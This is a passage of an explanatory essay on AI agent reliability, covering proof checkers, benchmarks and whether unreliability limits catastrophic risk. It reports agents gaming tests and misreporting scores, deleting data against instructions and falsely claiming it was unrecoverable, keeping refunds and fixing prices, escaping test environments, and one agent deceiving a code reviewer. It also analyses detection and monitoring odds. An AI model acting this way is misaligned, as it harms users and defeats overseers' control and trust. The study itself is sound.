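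The model also has to choose to use the tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a model reasoned first, decided to do a calculation without the code tool, and gave a confident wrong answer. With reasoning turned off, the same model passed the question to the tool. Developers now encourage models to use tools, and one of the prompts in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on that model, tells it to prefer running code to reasoning in words whenever possible. However, *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that although a code interpreter raised final accuracy on maths problems by up to 19.3 percentage points, the models' reasoning became shallower, and some correct answers rested on flawed arguments.

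Even so, code is cheaper than a model for any step that code can do. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a one-line function that counts the letter r in a word. Brooker estimates that a model good enough to count letters unaided costs about a million times as much per word.

In the accounts department, an agent could write a script that compares the three documents for each invoice and use the model only to read the scans. But if the script treated "1.860" as £1.86, it would underpay every invoice from that supplier, and it might send all 300 payments before a clerk checked any of them.

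### One chance to repair

A program may be able to check work that no program can do. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend and reorganise a Python program step by step. After each step, unit tests ran parts of the program and compared the results with the expected ones. A model that failed the tests got one chance to fix its code.

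GPT-5 got furthest along the chains and repaired the largest share of its failures. Across all ten models, however, depth and skill at repair were only partly related, and some smaller models were good at repair without getting very far. Under the repair formula, more frequent failures can offset better repair. A model that fails 5% of steps and repairs a fifth of those failures has a 4% error rate, as does a model that fails 10% of steps and repairs three-fifths of those failures. Both would have a 50% horizon of 17 steps. The test itself creates some link between depth and repair, because a successful repair lets the chain continue.

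A team choosing a model for a job with good tests should therefore look at its repair rate as well as its first-attempt success rate, but few benchmarks report repair rates.

Checkers also help with plans. Albayaydh and colleagues describe results on TravelPlanner, which tests whether agents can plan trips of several days under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and reasoning models combined with formal verifiers and critics reached about 65% in the best case. Differences between the models may explain part of the increase from 10% to 65%, and about a third of the plans still failed even in the best case.

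### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language in which theorem statements and their proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Without a checker, a writer would have to average no more than about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing that much without a mistake. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), which announced an earlier project, reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems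 to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem.

Nobody needs to know Claude's error rate to trust either proof. As Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts it, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The reasoning is easy to put into a formula. Suppose each attempt at a step is right with probability q, right attempts always pass, wrong ones pass with probability f, and the agent retries until something passes. Then the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

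(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f)

| Chance that an attempt is right (q) | Wrong share if f = 0 | If f = 1% | If f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 10% | 0 | 8% | 47% |

When f is zero, every proof that passes is correct, whatever the value of q. An agent with a low q needs more attempts, 1/q on average, and may never find a proof. The checker also stops errors from compounding, since an agent cannot use a lemma until the kernel has accepted it.

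Everything then depends on f, and mathematicians checked it carefully. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 modules and rejected none, and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers used have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. The communities certified the result as correct a day after the release.

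Claude has also proved properties of working software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs, made with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. Experts used to spend years on this kind of work for a single project.

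### Wrong statements and weak tests

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes its statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. This was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, points out that Alpöge therefore could not have tailored it to the proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the 17 million lines was the one in Mathlib.

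The release also proves results about related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, using statements that came from the release itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a "less than" in place of "less than or equal to" excludes real exceptions to the rule. With the wrong sign, the statement would have been false and no proof could have passed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a theorem is about all numbers with some property, but the property is defined so that no number has it, the theorem can be proved but is worthless.

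The software proofs establish less than the phrase "verified library" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specified entry points into the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs exit without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs don't cover whether the output is correct, so a library that added up invoices wrongly could still satisfy one.

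Most work has no formal statement, only tests, and the tests are often bad. According to *Veritas* (2026), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid solution. They discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall, and the 500 in the cleaned-up version came from the remainder. Tests are a routine part of software work, but even after this expert review, 26 of the 500 tasks turned out a year later to have tests that accepted wrong repairs.

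The scoring of the Apple puzzles may have a fault of this kind too. Song and colleagues write that they kept the original boat sizes for River Crossing, and they credit DeepSeek-R1 with four successes out of five with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Those puzzles have no solution with the original three-person boat, so either the boat was larger or the scoring program accepted impossible answers. If the program also rejected correct answers, that could explain why no model solved Checker Jumping with three checkers a side, even with code, although a simple search finds the 15-move solution.

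*Veritas* also gives an example closer to accounting work. Company policy requires an agent to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund and to report back afterwards, but neither step is in the request. A test that compares only the final balances would pass an agent that skipped both.

Reports and spreadsheets may have no tests to run. *VeriHarness* (2026) instead uses agents as checkers and, where their claims conflict, tests the claims against the source files. Revising work using this evidence raised scores by 6.2 points with one model and 6.4 with another. The gain is useful but far smaller than what a proof checker achieves, and a checker built from language models can make the same errors as the agent it checks.

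### Passing the test without doing the task

The formula assumes that wrong attempts pass the checker only by luck. But an agent that can see the test or guess its contents can aim to pass it without doing the task correctly. Researchers call this reward hacking, because a model rewarded in training for passing tests gets the same reward when it passes this way.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) measures cheating by giving agents a programming problem they cannot pass honestly. One expected answer in the test file is wrong, so every correct solution fails that test. The instructions forbid agents to work around the tests and tell them to stop and explain if they cannot complete the task. An agent whose code passes every test must therefore have cheated.

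In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained by reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, so a model doesn't have to cheat to score well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) also found that difficulty mattered. Gui gave nine models 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The models could not get the published repairs, because Gui had cut off the network and removed the later history of each project. Nearly all of them still searched for the repairs, mostly on the hardest tasks. No model searched on two of the easiest tasks, one of which was to correct a malformed email address. The exception was Claude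 Opus 4.8, which essentially never searched on any task.

Some of this may be ordinary resourcefulness. Gui mentions no instruction against looking for an existing fix, and an engineer working on a Linux bug would probably look for one too. But one model reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the answer might have been left behind, which is harder to excuse. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

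A model's not cheating on one test is weak evidence that it won't cheat on another. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) finds that whether agents cheat depends largely on the task, while their methods depend on the model. Agents cheated in none of the runs on a set of competition maths problems, but in most of the runs on a test of tool calls. The open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cheated most often, nearly always by writing training examples to match the test questions they had failed. Older Claude models had a 0% cheating rate on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but Claude Fable 5 used the widest range of cheating methods on *Open-Endedness Bench*, including reporting a score on part of a test as the score on the whole test.

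In a long procedure, passing a check without doing the work correctly is a worse kind of error than a slip. It appears where the work is hardest, can recur on every run, and is recorded as a pass. For example, a nightly check that an accounts department's ledger balances would catch most typing slips. But an agent that could not make the ledger balance might post the difference to a miscellaneous account, and the check would pass.

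### Errors in tool calls and checks that come too late

An agent with good tools can still call them wrongly. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a classification with seven types of mistake, including calling a function that does not exist, giving an argument the wrong name or type, and giving it the wrong value. Software can reject most of these automatically. For example, a payment system can reject a date entered in the amount field. But a wrong value in the right format passes. When an instruction leaves out something the tool requires, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking, and an invented bank account number with valid check digits would pass a format check.

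According to the same review, models choose single tool calls fairly well but do much worse over long sequences in which they have to keep track of earlier results. Using code reduces the number of calls, but each remaining call can still affect the outside world.

Proofs and programs have an advantage over payments because an agent can try them out first. A rejected proof uses some computing time, but Claude could submit as many as it liked. An agent can't try out a payment, so the check has to come before the agent sends it and can use only what the firm knows at that moment. For example, an agent can pay an invoice on Monday that matches the order and the goods receipt in every line, and the warehouse can reject half the delivery on Tuesday.

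## Reports from agents in use

In ordinary work, people choose which tasks to give agents, and nobody controls how long the tasks are or prepares an answer key. Until autumn 2026, most evidence about how agents perform in these conditions was anecdotal. OpenAI and Google have since published figures on the tasks their own staff delegate to agents, which can be compared with the benchmark horizons.

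### What agents finish inside the companies

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each delegated task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company also announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It defined the intern as working under human direction, so the announcement is compatible with the need for interventions.

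A follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", gave rates for work done without any human intervention. EconoTimes reports these:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

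Doubling the length of the task lowered the success rate less than the basic formula predicts. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time, the formula predicts about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate in October was 35%. The kind of work affected success more than length did. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models.

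Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its October model. The company's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says people remain involved even where agents have taken over parts of the work.

### Are the benchmark horizons thirty times too long?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared both companies' data with horizons estimated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon for the same model was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number; METR did not measure them.

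Naam also gives an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September, and puts it at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios were calculated from the same internal horizons, the matched benchmark horizons were a little over six hours.

Six hours is believable, since METR's November result implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours. The 26.7-hour figure looks too long by comparison and may belong to another company's model. The ratios worth debating are therefore 33 and 41.

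The 12 minutes can be checked roughly against the table above. Place each band at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw the two curves from the time-horizon debate through the two points:

| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
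| Weibull | 35 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

The October values at 80% success fall on either side of Naam's 12 minutes, so the arithmetic seems sound. These bands give weaker support to Naam's other claim, that the internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Between March and October, that horizon either barely changed or tripled, depending on the curve. The 50% horizon doubled about every four or five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months.

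The ratio is hard to interpret, mainly because the two sides may count human hours differently. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas an estimate for an OpenAI researcher's task may assume someone who knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates do assume an insider, a correction of that size would reduce the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. OpenAI describes its unit only as the estimated time a human would take, without specifying whether that person knows the code.

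Naam answers three objections: that ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. The last matters because a researcher can ask for a fix to a bug that lies in somebody else's system, while benchmark designers try to remove tasks nobody can do. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible at every length, the logistic curve's 80% horizon on the rest would be 44 minutes instead of 16, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

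The count of unassisted successes is also strict, because it excludes any task in which a researcher stepped in halfway, whether to rescue the agent or to try a better idea. Benchmark agents, by contrast, get complete instructions at the start, and nobody changes them.

Some of the gap is probably real, though, and METR's staff expected one. METR wrote in an earlier note that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, which could bias the selection. The note also cites SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should track an engineer's hours. Training is another reason, according to Newsroom America, because reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder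 to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a thirtyfold difference between a benchmark and an office is well within the range it expects.

Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can be trusted with at work. The figure of 33 reflects differences in task, unit and scoring as well as unreliability, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

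### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench and Project Vend are closer to a matched pair, because the same small company, Andon Labs, was involved in both. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. No single decision is difficult, but a run can last thousands of messages and more than 20 million tokens.

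Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended with less money than it started with. In that run, the agent assumed a delivery had arrived as soon as its due date came, so it tried to restock before the goods were there and failed. Waiting until later in the day would have fixed the problem, but the agent concluded that the business had collapsed, tried to close it, and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

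The agent's first mistake, misreading a delivery date, was minor and reversible, but the actions it then based on that mistake caused the damage. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's context filled up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them well. The long run gave it more chances to make such a mistake, and the harness had no way to get the agent back on course.

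That spring, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with Andon Labs' staff doing the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, mostly for reasons that the simulation had left out. Real customers wrote messages and talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items, whereas the simulated customers had followed a demand formula. The agent also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and, for a time, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

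The agent repeated some of these mistakes after someone pointed them out. An employee asked why it gave a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end the discount, but was offering it again within days. A supervisor who checked only the announcement would have thought the problem was fixed.

The strangest episode resembled the Vending-Bench simulation more closely. Around 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, then claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It decided that this was an April Fool's joke and went back to normal work, whereas derailed runs in the simulation rarely recovered. One recovery in one shop is too little evidence to show that real surroundings help, although real customers do contradict an agent's false claims about itself.

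In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran shops in several offices and mostly stopped losing money. The models had better tools for tracking stock and customers. Anthropic gave much of the credit to a procedure that required the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. A second agent acting as chief executive helped less. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

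Vending-Bench 2, a newer version of the simulation released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn. Andon Labs also found that the model, which had been told to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, had promised a customer a refund and kept the money, and had arranged prices with competing agents. An agent that can keep a business going for a year no longer fails by losing track of a delivery, but it may now raise its score through conduct that would worry an owner.

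### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it daily. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. On about the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

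The agent reported that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run a command that changed the database. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

The agent's first failure was to send a single command to the live database when it should have stopped and asked. Its second was to report wrongly that the data could not be recovered, which could have done more harm than the first. If Lemkin had believed the report, the loss would have become permanent even though the data was recoverable.

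It is hard to tell whether the project's length made the agent less reliable. The project had run for more than a week, and the agent had already ignored instructions and invented data, so self-conditioning is a possible cause. But an agent can also issue a bad command without a long history. Even if the risk per command were small and constant, the agent would eventually issue a bad one, and it ran many commands over nine days.

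The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Either change would have prevented this deletion however accurate the agent was at each step, as would removing its write access during the freeze.

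### An instruction lost in a summary

A model's context has a maximum size, and the record of a long job can outgrow it. Many harnesses then have a model summarise the older part of the record and continue from the summary, a process developers call compaction. Chen and colleagues note that compaction lets an agent work on a long task with a short context "at some risk to correctness". In SkillHorizon, agents lost results this way but could usually recover them with extra checks. Losing an instruction is worse, because nothing in the remaining text prompts the agent to look for it.

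Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to take no action until told. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger and triggered a compaction, which by Yue's account dropped the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the process.

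Length mattered more clearly here than in the Replit case, because the same request had worked when the text was short. The amount of text mattered rather than the number of decisions, so one very long email could in principle have the same effect as a thousand short ones.

The basic formula applies to instructions as well as steps. If an instruction survives each compaction with probability 0.98, it survives ten compactions about 82% of the time and fifty about 36%. Once the instruction is lost, the agent can empty the inbox while its step accuracy still looks perfect, as it did in Serval's ledger.

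The stop messages were new, so compaction doesn't explain why they failed. They may have waited in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing. That would be a fault in the harness, and a more alarming one, because a stop command is the last defence.

A harness can leave standing instructions out of the text it summarises and reinsert them after each compaction. This protects against forgetting, but the agent could still disobey. Letting the agent read and label emails but not delete them would have protected the inbox whether the agent forgot or disobeyed. A limit on deletions per minute would also have helped protect it, as would a stop button that ends the process instead of sending the model another message. Email services commonly keep deleted messages for some weeks, so this accident is easier to reverse than a wrong payment.

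In the accounts department, the equivalent would be the rule that a clerk must approve any change to a supplier's bank details. The manager states the rule before the first invoice. By invoice 212, the harness has summarised the record several times, and a summary full of amounts and invoice numbers could easily have left the rule out. A test on twenty invoices would not have caught this, because the record would have been too short to trigger a summary.

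### One wrong sign

Errors can also spread through finished work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts.

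The failed step was a very small mistake, but the harm it could do depended on how much later work relied on it, as with the wrong entry in a table of bank details. The harm was slight in this case because manuscripts are easy to withdraw. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty argument.

### Counts without denominators

These accidents can't establish a failure rate, because millions of people use coding agents and those who have no trouble have little reason to post about it. Official counts also lack a total for comparison. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. Eighty escapes is an alarming number, but the rate could be large or tiny depending on how many times the agents were run. The Rundown AI reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays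 per researcher per day. At that level, 500 researchers would produce more than 2,800 agent workdays every day.

Even a record containing only successful runs would help. If an agent processes 900 invoices over three months without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 300, assuming errors are independent. At a rate of 1 in 300, the chance of at least one error in the next 300 invoices, about a month's work, is still 63%. Three months without an error are therefore compatible with an agent that makes a mistake in most months, though most managers would take them as proof that the agent is reliable.

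Companies' favourable numbers need the same care. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports Google's statement that engineers using the model submitted over 35% more agent-written code while rollbacks fell by nearly a third. A rollback undoes a change that has already gone in, so this is a useful measure of reliability in real use, though it misses faults that nobody notices. The rate per submission roughly halved if the drop is in the total number of rollbacks, or fell by nearly a third if the figure is already a rate.

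The failures that get publicized tend to be sudden, visible and easy to describe. Lemkin and Yue both had large audiences, and both of their agents produced apologies that people wanted to share. An agent that omits one discrepancy note in every hundred invoices will not make the news, and its owner may never find out. Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of harm from dramatic deletions and understate the harm from less visible errors by an unknown amount.

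These reports are weakest on causes. The "panic" in the Replit case comes from an explanation the model wrote when asked, and a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. Yue's diagnosis is better supported, because compaction leaves a trace and the small inbox offers a comparison, but it is still based on one run. To settle the cause, an investigator would need the exact text in the model's context when it chose the first deletion, and would have to run the model repeatedly from that point with the instruction restored. If the deletions stopped, the lost instruction was the cause. Users rarely keep that text, and a harness that compacts its history may have discarded it.

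## Whether unreliability limits the risk from autonomous AI

An agent can empty an inbox with one wrong command, but to cause a catastrophe by itself it would need a long series of successful actions. Each step depends on earlier ones, some allow only one try, and any failure may alert somebody. If such a project had 500 steps and the agent had a 1% chance of making an irreparable mistake at each, only about one attempt in 150 would succeed.

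An agent hiding a project from its operators would also get no help when something went wrong, and defenders would be working to stop it. In ordinary work, OpenAI's researchers often had to step in on tasks of a few hours. An agent's success rate in ordinary work may therefore overstate what it could do in secret.

The argument depends on agents often making mistakes that end the project, and on failed attempts leaving them fewer chances to try again. Risk assessments and simulated attacks provide some evidence on both points.

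### Assessments that rely on limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a chapter on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first of the chapter's eight main claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful work without anyone noticing. The worst case is a hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. If the company's tests had missed such a misalignment, much of the protection would come from what the models cannot do.

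METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This weakens the argument that unreliability limits risk, because that argument relies partly on somebody noticing a failed attempt.

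Limited capability includes more than unreliability, because an agent may also lack knowledge or judgement that no number of retries would supply. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and concluded that it was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate weeks-long frontier research projects. The failures METR described were misread instructions and poor choices about what to measure, which are closer to errors of judgement than to slips in a long routine. Mythos 5 also did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its capabilities.

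A low rating that depends on limited capability can change with the next model. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports. The company also rates the danger that AI will automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument about that danger and expected the company to revise the public version. In August, according to the same blog post, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" but was less confident in it, and models had become too capable for its best tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk was low for the models of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

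### Simulated attacks on company networks

Simulated network attacks test the argument that unreliability limits risk more directly, because they have many dependent steps and the agent gets no human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a 32-step simulation that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts.

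AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported newer results in May 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six attempts out of ten, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three out of ten. GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three out of ten. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. Its results on the second simulation are better evidence of a real change, which came from a new version of the same model.

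The basic formula fits these runs poorly. If a model finished 32 equally difficult steps 30% of the time, its step accuracy would be about 96%, and its failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs in the earlier test stopped after nearly 18 steps on average, probably because they got stuck at particular hard steps late in the chain. An agent stuck at a hard step can keep trying until its budget runs out, and AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond the largest budget it tested, 100 million tokens.

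A real attacker could not retry so freely. The simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI does not penalise an agent for setting off an alert. The agent also starts with access to the network. The results are good evidence that the length of an attack alone no longer stops the best agents, but they do not show whether anyone would catch those agents.

AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks no longer show the limit either. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. AISI acknowledges that its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones. In 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which developers can use to argue that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities, but such an argument needs tests that the model fails.

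### Harmful conduct in a July test

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents went outside the exercise and took a total of 19 harmful or unauthorised actions that nobody had told them to take. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

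In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. When someone challenged the agent, it disguised its earlier activity and considered continuing under a new identity.

The attempt failed because a human reviewer refused the code, not because the agent made too many slips. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent's response when challenged also shows that an agent can try to recover after being partly detected.

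The conditions were unusual. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. This makes the agent's aims harder to judge, but the reviewer was a real person regardless of what the agent believed.

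Later tests don't show a consistent trend. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In replays of the July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may not carry over to situations that look real.

### Three hundred attempts and three hundred runs

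An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation applies to accidents, so an agent that fails in 1% of its runs has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 runs.

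| Success rate per run | At least one success in 300 | At least one failure in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 26% |

If an agent's success rate on a task is between 1% and 99%, 300 runs will very probably include both a success and a failure. An agent can therefore be much too unreliable for a payments office and still be useful to someone who needs only one success and can tolerate 299 failures. However, processing invoices and carrying out a harmful project would differ in difficulty, so the same agent could succeed 99% of the time on invoices and far less than 1% of the time on the harmful project.

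Detection can change the attacker's half of the table a great deal. Suppose a share d of failed attempts leads someone to shut the whole project down. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Success rate per attempt | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% |

Suppose an agent can keep retrying a task, but one failure in ten is detected and ends the project. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts then has a 9% chance of ever succeeding, while one that succeeds on 30% of attempts has an 81% chance. Detection therefore limits the risk well when the agent is unreliable, but loses much of its value as the agent improves.

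Detection can be slow. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the harmful conduct had begun up to three days earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

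Those cases also show that rare accidents add up over many runs. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, far lower than the 1% in the example. At that rate, a company that performs 141,000 such runs still has a 95% chance of at least one incident.

The formulas hold only if attempts are independent, and real attempts often are not. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 1% because it always succeeds against one target in a hundred and never against the others. Attacking one randomly chosen target 300 times then gives a 1% chance of success, while attacking 300 different targets once each still gives 95%. Repeated attempts are therefore much more useful to an attacker who will accept any victim. Attempts can also build on one another, as in the AISI incident, where later agents found and used messages and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

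Shared faults also make accidents cluster. If 300 copies of an agent share a fault that appears on one day in a hundred, a clerk who checks a few runs each day would probably see nothing wrong until all 300 fail at once.

Each attempt also costs money, which protects people from agents with low success rates. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time would use up to 10 billion tokens per success on average, while one that succeeds 60% of the time would use up to about 170 million. Greater reliability therefore makes each success cheaper even if the token price stays the same.

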